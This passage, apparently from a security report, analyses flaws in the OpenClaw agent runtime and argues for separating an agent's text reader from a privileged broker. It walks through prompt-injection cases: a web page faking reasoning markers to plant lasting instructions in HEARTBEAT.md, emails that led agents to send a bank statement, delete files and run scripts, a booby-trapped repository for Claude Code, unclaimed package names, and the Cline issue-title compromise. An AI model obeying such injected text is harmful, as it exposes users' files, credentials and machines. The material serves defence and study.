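Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Local LLM Agents as Vulnerable Runtimes*, looked for patterns in OpenClaw's flaws that a program could find. They collected all 602 advisories from 31 January to 15 May 2026. They dropped 130 because they could not recover the code change that fixed the flaw, and 26 because the affected files contained no JavaScript or TypeScript that their tools could scan. Of the remaining 446, 12 were critical and 134 high in severity.

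The researchers used the 229 advisories from before April to write rules for Semgrep and CodeQL, two programs that search source code for risky patterns. One rule flags code that builds a file path from outside input without checking that the result stays inside the permitted folder. They then tested the rules on the 217 later advisories.

| Program | Flaws found with standard rules | Flaws found with the added rules |
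|---|---|---|
| Semgrep | 21.7% | 66.8% |
| CodeQL | 13.8% | 75.1% |

These percentages come from lenient scoring, which counted a flaw as found if the program flagged anything in a file that the fix later changed, even an unrelated line. The two programs produced 3,473 and 3,756 warnings on the full code as it stood in June. A reviewer checked 25 from each, and only 6 of the 50 matched the pattern the rule was meant to find. At that rate, a maintainer would have to read about eight warnings to find one match, which might still be harmless.

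The audit is more useful for showing that the runtime's parser, skill loader, memory writer and network client all run with the same privileges, so a flaw in any of them can expose everything the agent can reach. Bypassed authorisation was the largest class, with 77 of the 446 flaws. Zhang and colleagues point out that such flaws can compromise an agent even when its model refuses every dangerous request.

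Separating message reading from command execution would not remove these flaws. But as with privilege separation in OpenSSH, a flaw in the code that parses chat messages would expose only the message reader's privileges.

The audit covers only OpenClaw, and it misses the same kinds of flaw as the advisories. Zhang and colleagues note that their data leaves out kinds of flaw the maintainers don't recognise.

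The Semgrep rules found only 37.5% of the incomplete lists of forbidden items, and the CodeQL rules found only 50%. Code with a missing entry looks like code with a complete list, so a program can find the gap only if someone specifies what belongs there.

### Filters that read command strings

A command filter has a related problem. It checks the text of a command before the shell runs it. Shell commands are written in a small programming language, so the shell first splits the line into parts, replaces some of them with other values and works out which programs to run. The filter has to predict the result with its own, usually simpler, version of these rules. If the two versions disagree about a line, the shell runs a different command from the one the filter approved.

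Suwansathit and colleagues examined three such flaws that OpenClaw's developers fixed in late February. The filter was wrong about the structure of a line, the program that would eventually run, or the meaning of an option. The developers handled them as separate bugs, but all three came from assuming that a command's text is enough to identify what it does. The security company Adversa AI reported that the command filter and the shell interpreted some commands differently in 10 of the 11 agents it examined.

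Developers can fix each disagreement they learn about, but shells differ from one another, every program on the machine has its own options, and installing a new program can make an old rule wrong. Jing's results are consistent with this, since many disguised attacks got past the version of that broker that checked only command strings. OpenClaw's security audit has a similar weakness. Pirch and colleagues found that its search for one dangerous function matched only some of the ways to write it.

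Suwansathit and colleagues recommend refusing any command that the filter cannot fully interpret. They also suggest the simpler remedy of starting approved programs directly with a list of arguments, so that no shell interprets the command. The group's broker works this way. Someone still has to decide which arguments are safe for each program, but that is manageable when the only argument is one of ten service names.

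### The broker as a target

A common objection to privilege separation is that the broker becomes the new target, because it holds the privileges and everything the attacker wants has to pass through it. OpenClaw's gateway seems to support this objection. It connects all the other parts and has the most advisories, 121, of which 54 are high or critical in severity.

An attacker could combine three flaws in OpenClaw's gateway and the code around it. The first let a tool call choose which gateway OpenClaw connected to, so an attacker who influenced the model could direct the connection to their own server. Because of the second, OpenClaw sent its login token with the connection. With that token, the attacker could connect to the real gateway and use the third flaw to change the list of approved commands. OpenClaw's developers have fixed all three.

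The gateway differs from the group's broker in several ways that affect how likely such flaws are.

| | OpenClaw's gateway | The group's broker |
|---|---|---|
| Code | Part of a repository with 16,433 JavaScript and TypeScript files | One short program |
| Who connects | Chat adapters, the agent runtime, node hosts and command-line users, through a web server | The reader's account, through a local socket |
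| What it handles | Messages, logins, agent runs, approvals and forwarded commands | 40 possible requests |
| Where the checks are | Spread across many parts of the code | One table of permitted requests and a counter |

The repository contains much more than the gateway, so its size is only a rough guide, but it gives some idea of how hard the surrounding code is to check. When Zhang and colleagues ran CodeQL's 104 standard security queries on the repository, 21 did not finish within four hours. Jing's broker is small enough for one person to read in full, even though it does more than the group's would. It still had bugs that a design review missed.

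Some of the gateway's flaws come from its interfaces. A web server can have faults in how it displays pages or checks logins, while a broker that accepts connections from one local account has no pages or remote logins. The broker would lose part of this advantage if the owner added a web page for approvals. Running that page as a separate program that can only pass on the owner's answer would limit the damage from any flaw in the page.

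The most important problem is probably that the checks were scattered. Suwansathit and colleagues found that each part of OpenClaw handled trust separately, and no single check covered the whole path from the model's tool call to the shell. Each of the three flaws came from an assumption that was reasonable within its own part of the code. In the group's design, every privileged request goes through the same table, which none of the 40 requests can change. The owner edits the policy from a different account.

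The gateway's record is therefore a good argument against a large broker with a web interface and many duties, but a weaker one against a small broker. It also shows how a small broker could go wrong over the years, since an owner who keeps adding operations, users and remote access will end up with something like the gateway.

Even an attacker who took over the broker would gain less than one who took over the gateway. An attacker who controls the gateway's process can do whatever its account can do, which on a default OpenClaw installation includes running any shell command. An attacker who controlled the group's broker could stop the website and the database, but could not copy the private key without finding another flaw.

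This depends on the owner limiting the broker's privileges. Pirch and colleagues similarly argue that, in agents with a minimal core, moving a function out of the core helps only if the new component has fewer privileges and the core checks its requests. The objection would apply to a broker that runs with full administrator rights because that was easier to set up.

The broker also adds an obstacle for an attacker. An attacker can take over an undivided agent that has a shell just by persuading the model. If that happens with probability p, and an attacker who has persuaded the model then finds a usable flaw in the broker with probability q, the chance of taking over the broker is p × q, which cannot exceed p. The objection would be right if the broker created a new way in that bypassed the reader, for example by accepting connections from the internet, but a broker that listens only to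 the reader's account creates no such route.

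## Case reports of text that led to commands

Most published cases of text leading an agent to run a command are demonstrations in which researchers attacked agents they had set up themselves. In one August 2026 study, researchers got harmless code to run inside real companies. The best-documented attack on real victims is the compromise of Cline, a programming agent, in February 2026.

### A web page that changed OpenClaw's instructions

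*Exploring the Security Risks of AI Assistants like OpenClaw* (McCauley, Schulz and colleagues, 2026) describes a demonstration attack on OpenClaw by researchers at the security company HiddenLayer. A user asks the agent to summarise a web page the researchers wrote, which contains an instruction to download and run a script. The page also imitates the markers OpenClaw uses for the model's reasoning, so the instruction looks like part of the model's own thinking.

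The model called the `exec` tool, and the runtime ran the command on the host without asking for approval. The script added lines to `HEARTBEAT.md`, a workspace file that OpenClaw copies into the system prompt of every new chat. By default, the model also carries out the tasks in this file every 30 minutes. The new lines were instructions to visit the researchers' server, look for tasks there and do them.

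A single request for a summary gave the researchers lasting control of the agent. They then used the server to make the agent send them its API keys and chat tokens, which OpenClaw had stored in plain text.

A reading agent without a shell could not have run the script, although the page could still have made the agent's summary false. Removing the shell might not have prevented the lasting change. In another of the researchers' examples, injected text made the model edit the user's stored memories, and the model then wrote in capital letters in every chat. An agent with no shell but with a tool for writing files could presumably do the same, so the reading agent should have no write access to its own instructions and memories.

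McCauley and colleagues similarly recommend putting the workspace behind a barrier the agent cannot bypass and having the user approve changes to the skills, tools and system prompt. They also recommend replacing the general shell tool with separate functions that have well-defined inputs, much like a broker's operations.

### Three more cases from MITRE

MITRE (2026), an American non-profit that maintains the ATLAS catalogue of attacks on AI systems, investigated the HiddenLayer demonstration and three other OpenClaw cases.

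| Case | Where the attack entered | What the researchers showed | What separation would have changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exposed control pages, 25 January | Chat box on pages that owners had left open to the internet | Credentials from the configuration file, and administrator rights inside the container | No commands through the chat box, but the credentials would still have been exposed |
| Poisoned skill, 26 January | Prompt hidden in a skill on a public marketplace | Code running on the user's system | A reader without a shell could not have run the code |
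| One-click attack, 1 February | Link to a hostile web page | Changed settings, an escape from the sandbox and commands on the host | The attacker would have gained only the reader's privileges and the broker's permitted requests |

Only the poisoned skill is a clear case of indirect prompt injection. A stranger using an exposed control page gives the agent orders directly, and a working login check would prevent this. The one-click attack exploited a software flaw through the victim's browser and didn't need to deceive a model.

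MITRE reports more than 4,000 downloads of the poisoned skill within an hour. However, the researchers had exploited flaws in the marketplace's API to make the skill look trustworthy, so the count is poor evidence of how many people used it.

One weakness MITRE found was that a single agent both takes in untrusted input and performs highly privileged actions. MITRE suggested dividing the agent into components as one remedy. It rated prompt injection against OpenClaw as "demonstrated" and some other techniques, such as tampering with skills, as "realized", meaning that attackers had used them in the wild.

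### Emails to a spare computer

Android Authority's *I hacked my own computer using OpenClaw and it was terrifyingly easy* (2026) describes a small test by the journalist Robert Triggs. He installed OpenClaw on a Raspberry Pi, a cheap single-board computer, with a throwaway Gmail account and some fake files. Every five minutes, a timer triggered the agent to fetch an unread email and summarise it. The agent used a small version of Qwen3 running on his own PC.

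Triggs sent the agent three requests from an address it did not know.

- The first asked for bank details. The agent listed the documents folder, chose a fake bank statement and emailed it to him.
- The second asked the agent to delete the documents folder, supposedly to hide a birthday surprise. The agent deleted it.
- The third asked the agent to run a script from the internet to fix an "IT problem". The agent ran it, and the script filled the computer with random folders and documents.

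In the first test, the agent worked out the commands itself, without Triggs telling it which file to send or how.

GPT-4o mini complied just as readily. GPT-5 nano read the financial documents but asked for confirmation before going further. Two of Google's Gemini Flash models would not delete files or run scripts without confirmation, though both looked for the financial documents. All of these models were small or cheap, and the LivePI tests suggest that stronger ones do better.

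The timer's instruction was to fetch the email with a shell command, so Triggs could not simply have removed the shell. Ordinary code would have had to fetch each email instead and pass its text to the reader. With no access to the documents or the shell, the reader could not have carried out any of the three requests. The bank statement could still have leaked if the broker had let the reader attach any file to a reply.

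### A repository with ordinary setup steps

Coding agents do much of their work on software projects through a shell. *Clone This Repo and I Own Your Machine* (Hall and Engelbrecht, 2026) demonstrates an attack on one such agent, Anthropic's Claude Code. Hall and Engelbrecht did the work for 0DIN, a Mozilla group that investigates security flaws in AI systems.

1. A developer copies an unfamiliar project from GitHub and asks Claude Code to get it running.
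2. Claude Code follows the setup notes and installs the required packages. The program then stops with an error message that names an initialisation command.
3. Claude Code runs this command to fix the error.
4. The command starts a script that fetches a value from an internet address record controlled by the attacker and runs it as a further command.
5. That command gives the attacker a remote shell under the developer's account, with access to any passwords and API keys the account can read.

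The repository's script runs whatever the attacker puts in the address record, so Hall and Engelbrecht's statement that the repository contains no malicious code is true only in a narrow sense. Help Net Security's *Mozilla warns of indirect prompt injection risk in AI coding agents* calls the attack a proof of concept. A developer who followed the setup notes by hand could also have fallen for it, but Claude Code made the attack easier by running each step without checking what the script would fetch.

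A disposable sandbox would help more here than a narrow broker, which is a poor fit when the developer has asked the agent to run a stranger's code. If the sandbox held no keys and could reach only approved addresses, the script could not have connected to the attacker's server. Hall and Engelbrecht recommend that agents show what a setup command will actually run, including anything its scripts fetch. But the attacker can change the fetched value at any time, so the agent would have to run the version the developer saw.

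More recent models are vulnerable to related attacks. AI Now Institute's *Exploit Brief* describes one that worked on Claude Code with models including Claude Sonnet 5 and Opus 4.8, and on OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5.5. The attacker spread instructions through a library's source code, and the user asked the agent to check that library for security flaws. Automatic review did not prevent the attack, which worked with Claude Code in auto mode and Codex in its similar "auto-review" mode.

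### Package names that nobody had registered

An `llms.txt` file describes a website to language models, often with instructions for installing the site owner's software. These instructions may name packages, bundles of code that developers download from public registries such as npm and PyPI. If nobody has registered a package name, anyone can claim it and upload code under it.

Schneier (2026), in *AI Coding Agents Are Installing Unknown/Untrusted Code on Corporate Networks*, quotes an account of how researchers at an Israeli start-up tested this. They scanned 6,214 domains belonging to defence contractors, large technology companies and members of the Fortune 500, and found 8,265 files of this type. On 120 of the sites, about 2%, one of these files pointed to packages or domains that nobody had registered. The Bosnian news site Mondo reports that the files contained 227 such commands.

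The researchers registered a handful of the names and uploaded code that only contacted their server and recorded which programs had led to each installation. Within an hour, the code ran at a Fortune 500 company. A few dozen more responses followed, from start-ups and other Fortune 500 companies. The recorded programs included Claude, Codex and Hermes, an agent from Nous Research. Unlike HiddenLayer, Triggs and 0DIN, these researchers had run code on other people's machines. The published figures don't show how many of the installations an agent started.

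This attack needs no hidden instruction. The company wrote the command in good faith, nobody altered its website, and the attacker controls only the code that a previously unclaimed name leads to. According to TechRadar's *Top AI tools including Claude, Codex, and Hermes installed suspicious code*, the unclaimed names came from outdated, incorrect or AI-invented documentation.

Defences against injected instructions are therefore of little use. A detector that scans the file finds an ordinary installation command, and a record of the text's origin correctly shows the company's own website. The model also has no obvious reason to refuse, because the user probably wants the company's software. Alon Hertz, one of the researchers, blamed agents and their human supervisors for accepting vendors' documentation without question.

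The weakness predates these files. In *Diving Deeper into AI Package Hallucinations*, Willison describes how the researcher Bar Lanyado registered a harmless package under a name that language models kept inventing. It had 30,000 downloads in three months.

Criminals have tried the method too. Mondo reports that a file on the website of Clerk, a software company, named an unregistered package, and someone registered the name to distribute real malware. Clerk has since fixed the file, but it is not known whether the malware infected anyone.

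A broker would stop this attack only if its policy covered the choice of package. If its `install` operation accepted any package name, the broker would allow the request because it is correctly typed. A list of approved packages would be safer, as long as whoever writes it doesn't copy names from the same documentation. The broker could also refuse packages that are only a few days old, which would have blocked the first installations in the study, but an attacker can wait until the package is old enough. The volunteer group's broker is immune because it has no `install` operation, but most developers could not work with an agent that couldn't install anything.

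### The compromise of Cline

In December 2025, Cline's developers set up an AI agent to sort GitHub issues, the bug reports and requests that anyone with a GitHub account could submit. The agent used Claude Opus 4.5 and could run shell commands. In *Post-mortem*, Cline's account of the incident, Rizwan (2026) calls this "functionally equivalent to giving every GitHub user shell access".

*Clinejection* (Khan, 2026) explains how an issue title could lead to the theft of the passwords Cline used to publish its software. The security researcher Adnan Khan found the flaw and reported it on 1 January. He got no useful reply, so he published it on 9 February.

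The sorting agent ran on a temporary machine with few GitHub permissions, and the only secret directly exposed there was a key for Anthropic's service. But GitHub let the agent share a file cache with the job that published Cline's nightly releases. An attacker with a shell could fill the cache with junk until GitHub deleted the legitimate files, then replace them with hostile ones. The release job, which had access to the publishing tokens, would then load the hostile files.

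On 17 February, someone used a stolen token to publish an altered version of Cline's command-line program. The evidence is stronger for some steps from text to harm than for others.

| Step | Evidence |
|---|---|
| A hostile issue was submitted | Michael Bargury, another security researcher, recovered it from a public archive of GitHub activity |
| The agent ran the command | No published log, but Khan reproduced this step in a copy of the repository |
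| The attacker tampered with the cache | Khan found release jobs from 31 January to 3 February that had failed in a way characteristic of cache tampering |
| The attacker used a publishing token | Cline confirmed the unauthorised release |
| Users received the altered program | Cline compared the release with the previous version |

*Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent* (Bargury, 2026) dates the issue to 28 January. The issue's title contained an instruction for the agent to install a package from the attacker's copy of Cline's code, and the package's installation script would then download and run another script. Khan was not certain that the intruder had entered through the sorting agent, but considered it the most obvious route. The recovered issue and Cline's account make that route very likely, even without a log of the command.

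In Khan's copy of the repository, Opus 4.5 followed his injected instruction in every test, even though it had resisted attacks best in the Gray Swan competition. One likely reason for the difference is that Cline's system inserted the issue title directly into the agent's prompt, where the user's instructions normally appear.

The attack did little harm. The altered version was available for about eight hours and installed OpenClaw on users' machines, but Cline found no other changes. Briefly's *Cline CLI 2.3.0 Supply Chain Attack Installed OpenClaw on Developer Systems* cites the security company StepSecurity's estimate of roughly 4,000 downloads. Bargury thinks the attacker was probably a bug hunter making a point, partly because the same GitHub account had probed another company's test project. The attacker had copied the method from Khan's public test repository before Khan announced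 the flaw.

Cline could have prevented the release even after the theft. It removed the sorting agent within 30 minutes of Khan's announcement, but when replacing its tokens, it deleted the wrong one and left the stolen one active.

Sorting issues does not require a shell. A reader could have read each issue and sent a broker typed requests to add a label from a fixed list or post a comment. The hostile title could then have caused a wrong label or a misleading comment, but could not have affected the cache. Cline similarly says any future automation of this kind will be read-only and have no shell. It also stopped using the cache in jobs that handle publishing passwords.

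The sorting agent could write files to the shared cache that the more privileged release job would later trust, even though the agent had its own machine and few permissions. A reader and a broker that share a folder could have the same problem.

GMO Flatt Security showed a similar weakness in the system that sorted issues for Anthropic's own Claude Code repository.

### Chat agents and coding agents

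A chat agent often doesn't need a shell for the job the attacker interrupts. The user in HiddenLayer's case wanted a summary of a web page, and Triggs wanted summaries of his email. An owner can run such jobs without a shell with little loss, provided something else fetches the text.

A coding agent normally needs to run commands, and many of them come from text its user did not write, such as an installation command in a setup guide. Because the user may want such commands run, hostile ones are harder to recognise and a short list of permitted operations is less practical. A disposable sandbox and restrictions on packages suit this work better.

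However, the agent's job matters more than the type of product. Cline makes a coding agent, but the agent that sorted its issues was doing a chat agent's job for the purposes of separation, because it read messages from strangers and had to label and answer them.

The two also differ in how an attacker reaches them. Someone can send an email to a chat agent at any time, and OpenClaw can act on it while its owner is asleep. The attacker in the 0DIN demonstration has to wait for a developer to open the repository. But a developer's machine may hold the passwords used to publish software, so one successful attack can spread to thousands of people.

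### The limits of case reports

Case reports show that an attack is possible but not how often it happens. Common Crawl's *A Content Analysis of llms.txt Files from the July 2026 Crawl Archive* (2026) examined 584,107 llms.txt files and found prompt injections in only a few. The web analytics company Ahrefs found that 97% of the llms.txt files on the sites it measured received no traffic in May 2026. Calculating a rate from the few dozen responses to the Israeli researchers' code would therefore require knowing how many agents read the 120 files and installed nothing.

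Two reports describe attempted attacks, though neither names a victim. McCauley and colleagues report that several skills on OpenClaw's marketplace contained instructions to download a program that steals passwords from Macs. Particle News' *Researchers confirm 10 live indirect prompt injections targeting AI agents* describes ten hostile texts that the security company Forcepoint found on live websites in April 2026. One was meant to delete files and another to send a $5,000 payment.

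Counting entries in an incident database would not give a reliable rate either. The OECD's public monitor of AI incidents and hazards has an entry for the 0DIN demonstration, *AI Coding Assistant Claude Code Exploited via Indirect Prompt Injection* (2026), although the researchers attacked nobody. Real attacks may also be missing. Bargury could recover the deleted Cline issue because a public archive had copied it, but private emails and chats have no such archive.

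Failed attempts are even harder to count, so a published success could have followed one attempt or several hundred. McCauley and colleagues give no success rate for their web page, and Triggs's test was too small to provide a useful one. The attacker who targeted Cline opened and closed more test issues over the next few days, but there is no public record of which ones worked.

The cases also cannot show how well separation would have worked against an attacker who expected it. These attackers wrote for agents that could both read text and run commands. An attacker who knew about a broker would have aimed at its permitted requests, at the person who approves them, or at something the two sides share, like the cache in Cline's case.
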